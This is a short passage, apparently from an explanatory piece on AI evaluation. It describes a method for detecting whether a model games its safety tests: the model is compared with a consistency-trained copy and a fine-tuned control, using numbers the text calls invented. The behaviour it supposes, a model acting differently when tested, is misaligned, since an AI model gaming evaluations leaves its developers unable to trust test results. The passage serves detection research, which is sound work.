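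Imran and colleagues would instead keep the main model unchanged, make a consistency-trained copy available alongside it, and compare the two to look for evaluation gaming. A control model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would help rule out side effects of the extra training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main model misbehaves in 2% of tests and the copy in 12%. If the control misbehaves in 10%, most of the difference is probably a side effect of fine-tuning. If the control stays at 2%, the developer has a much better reason to suspect that the main model was gaming the tests.
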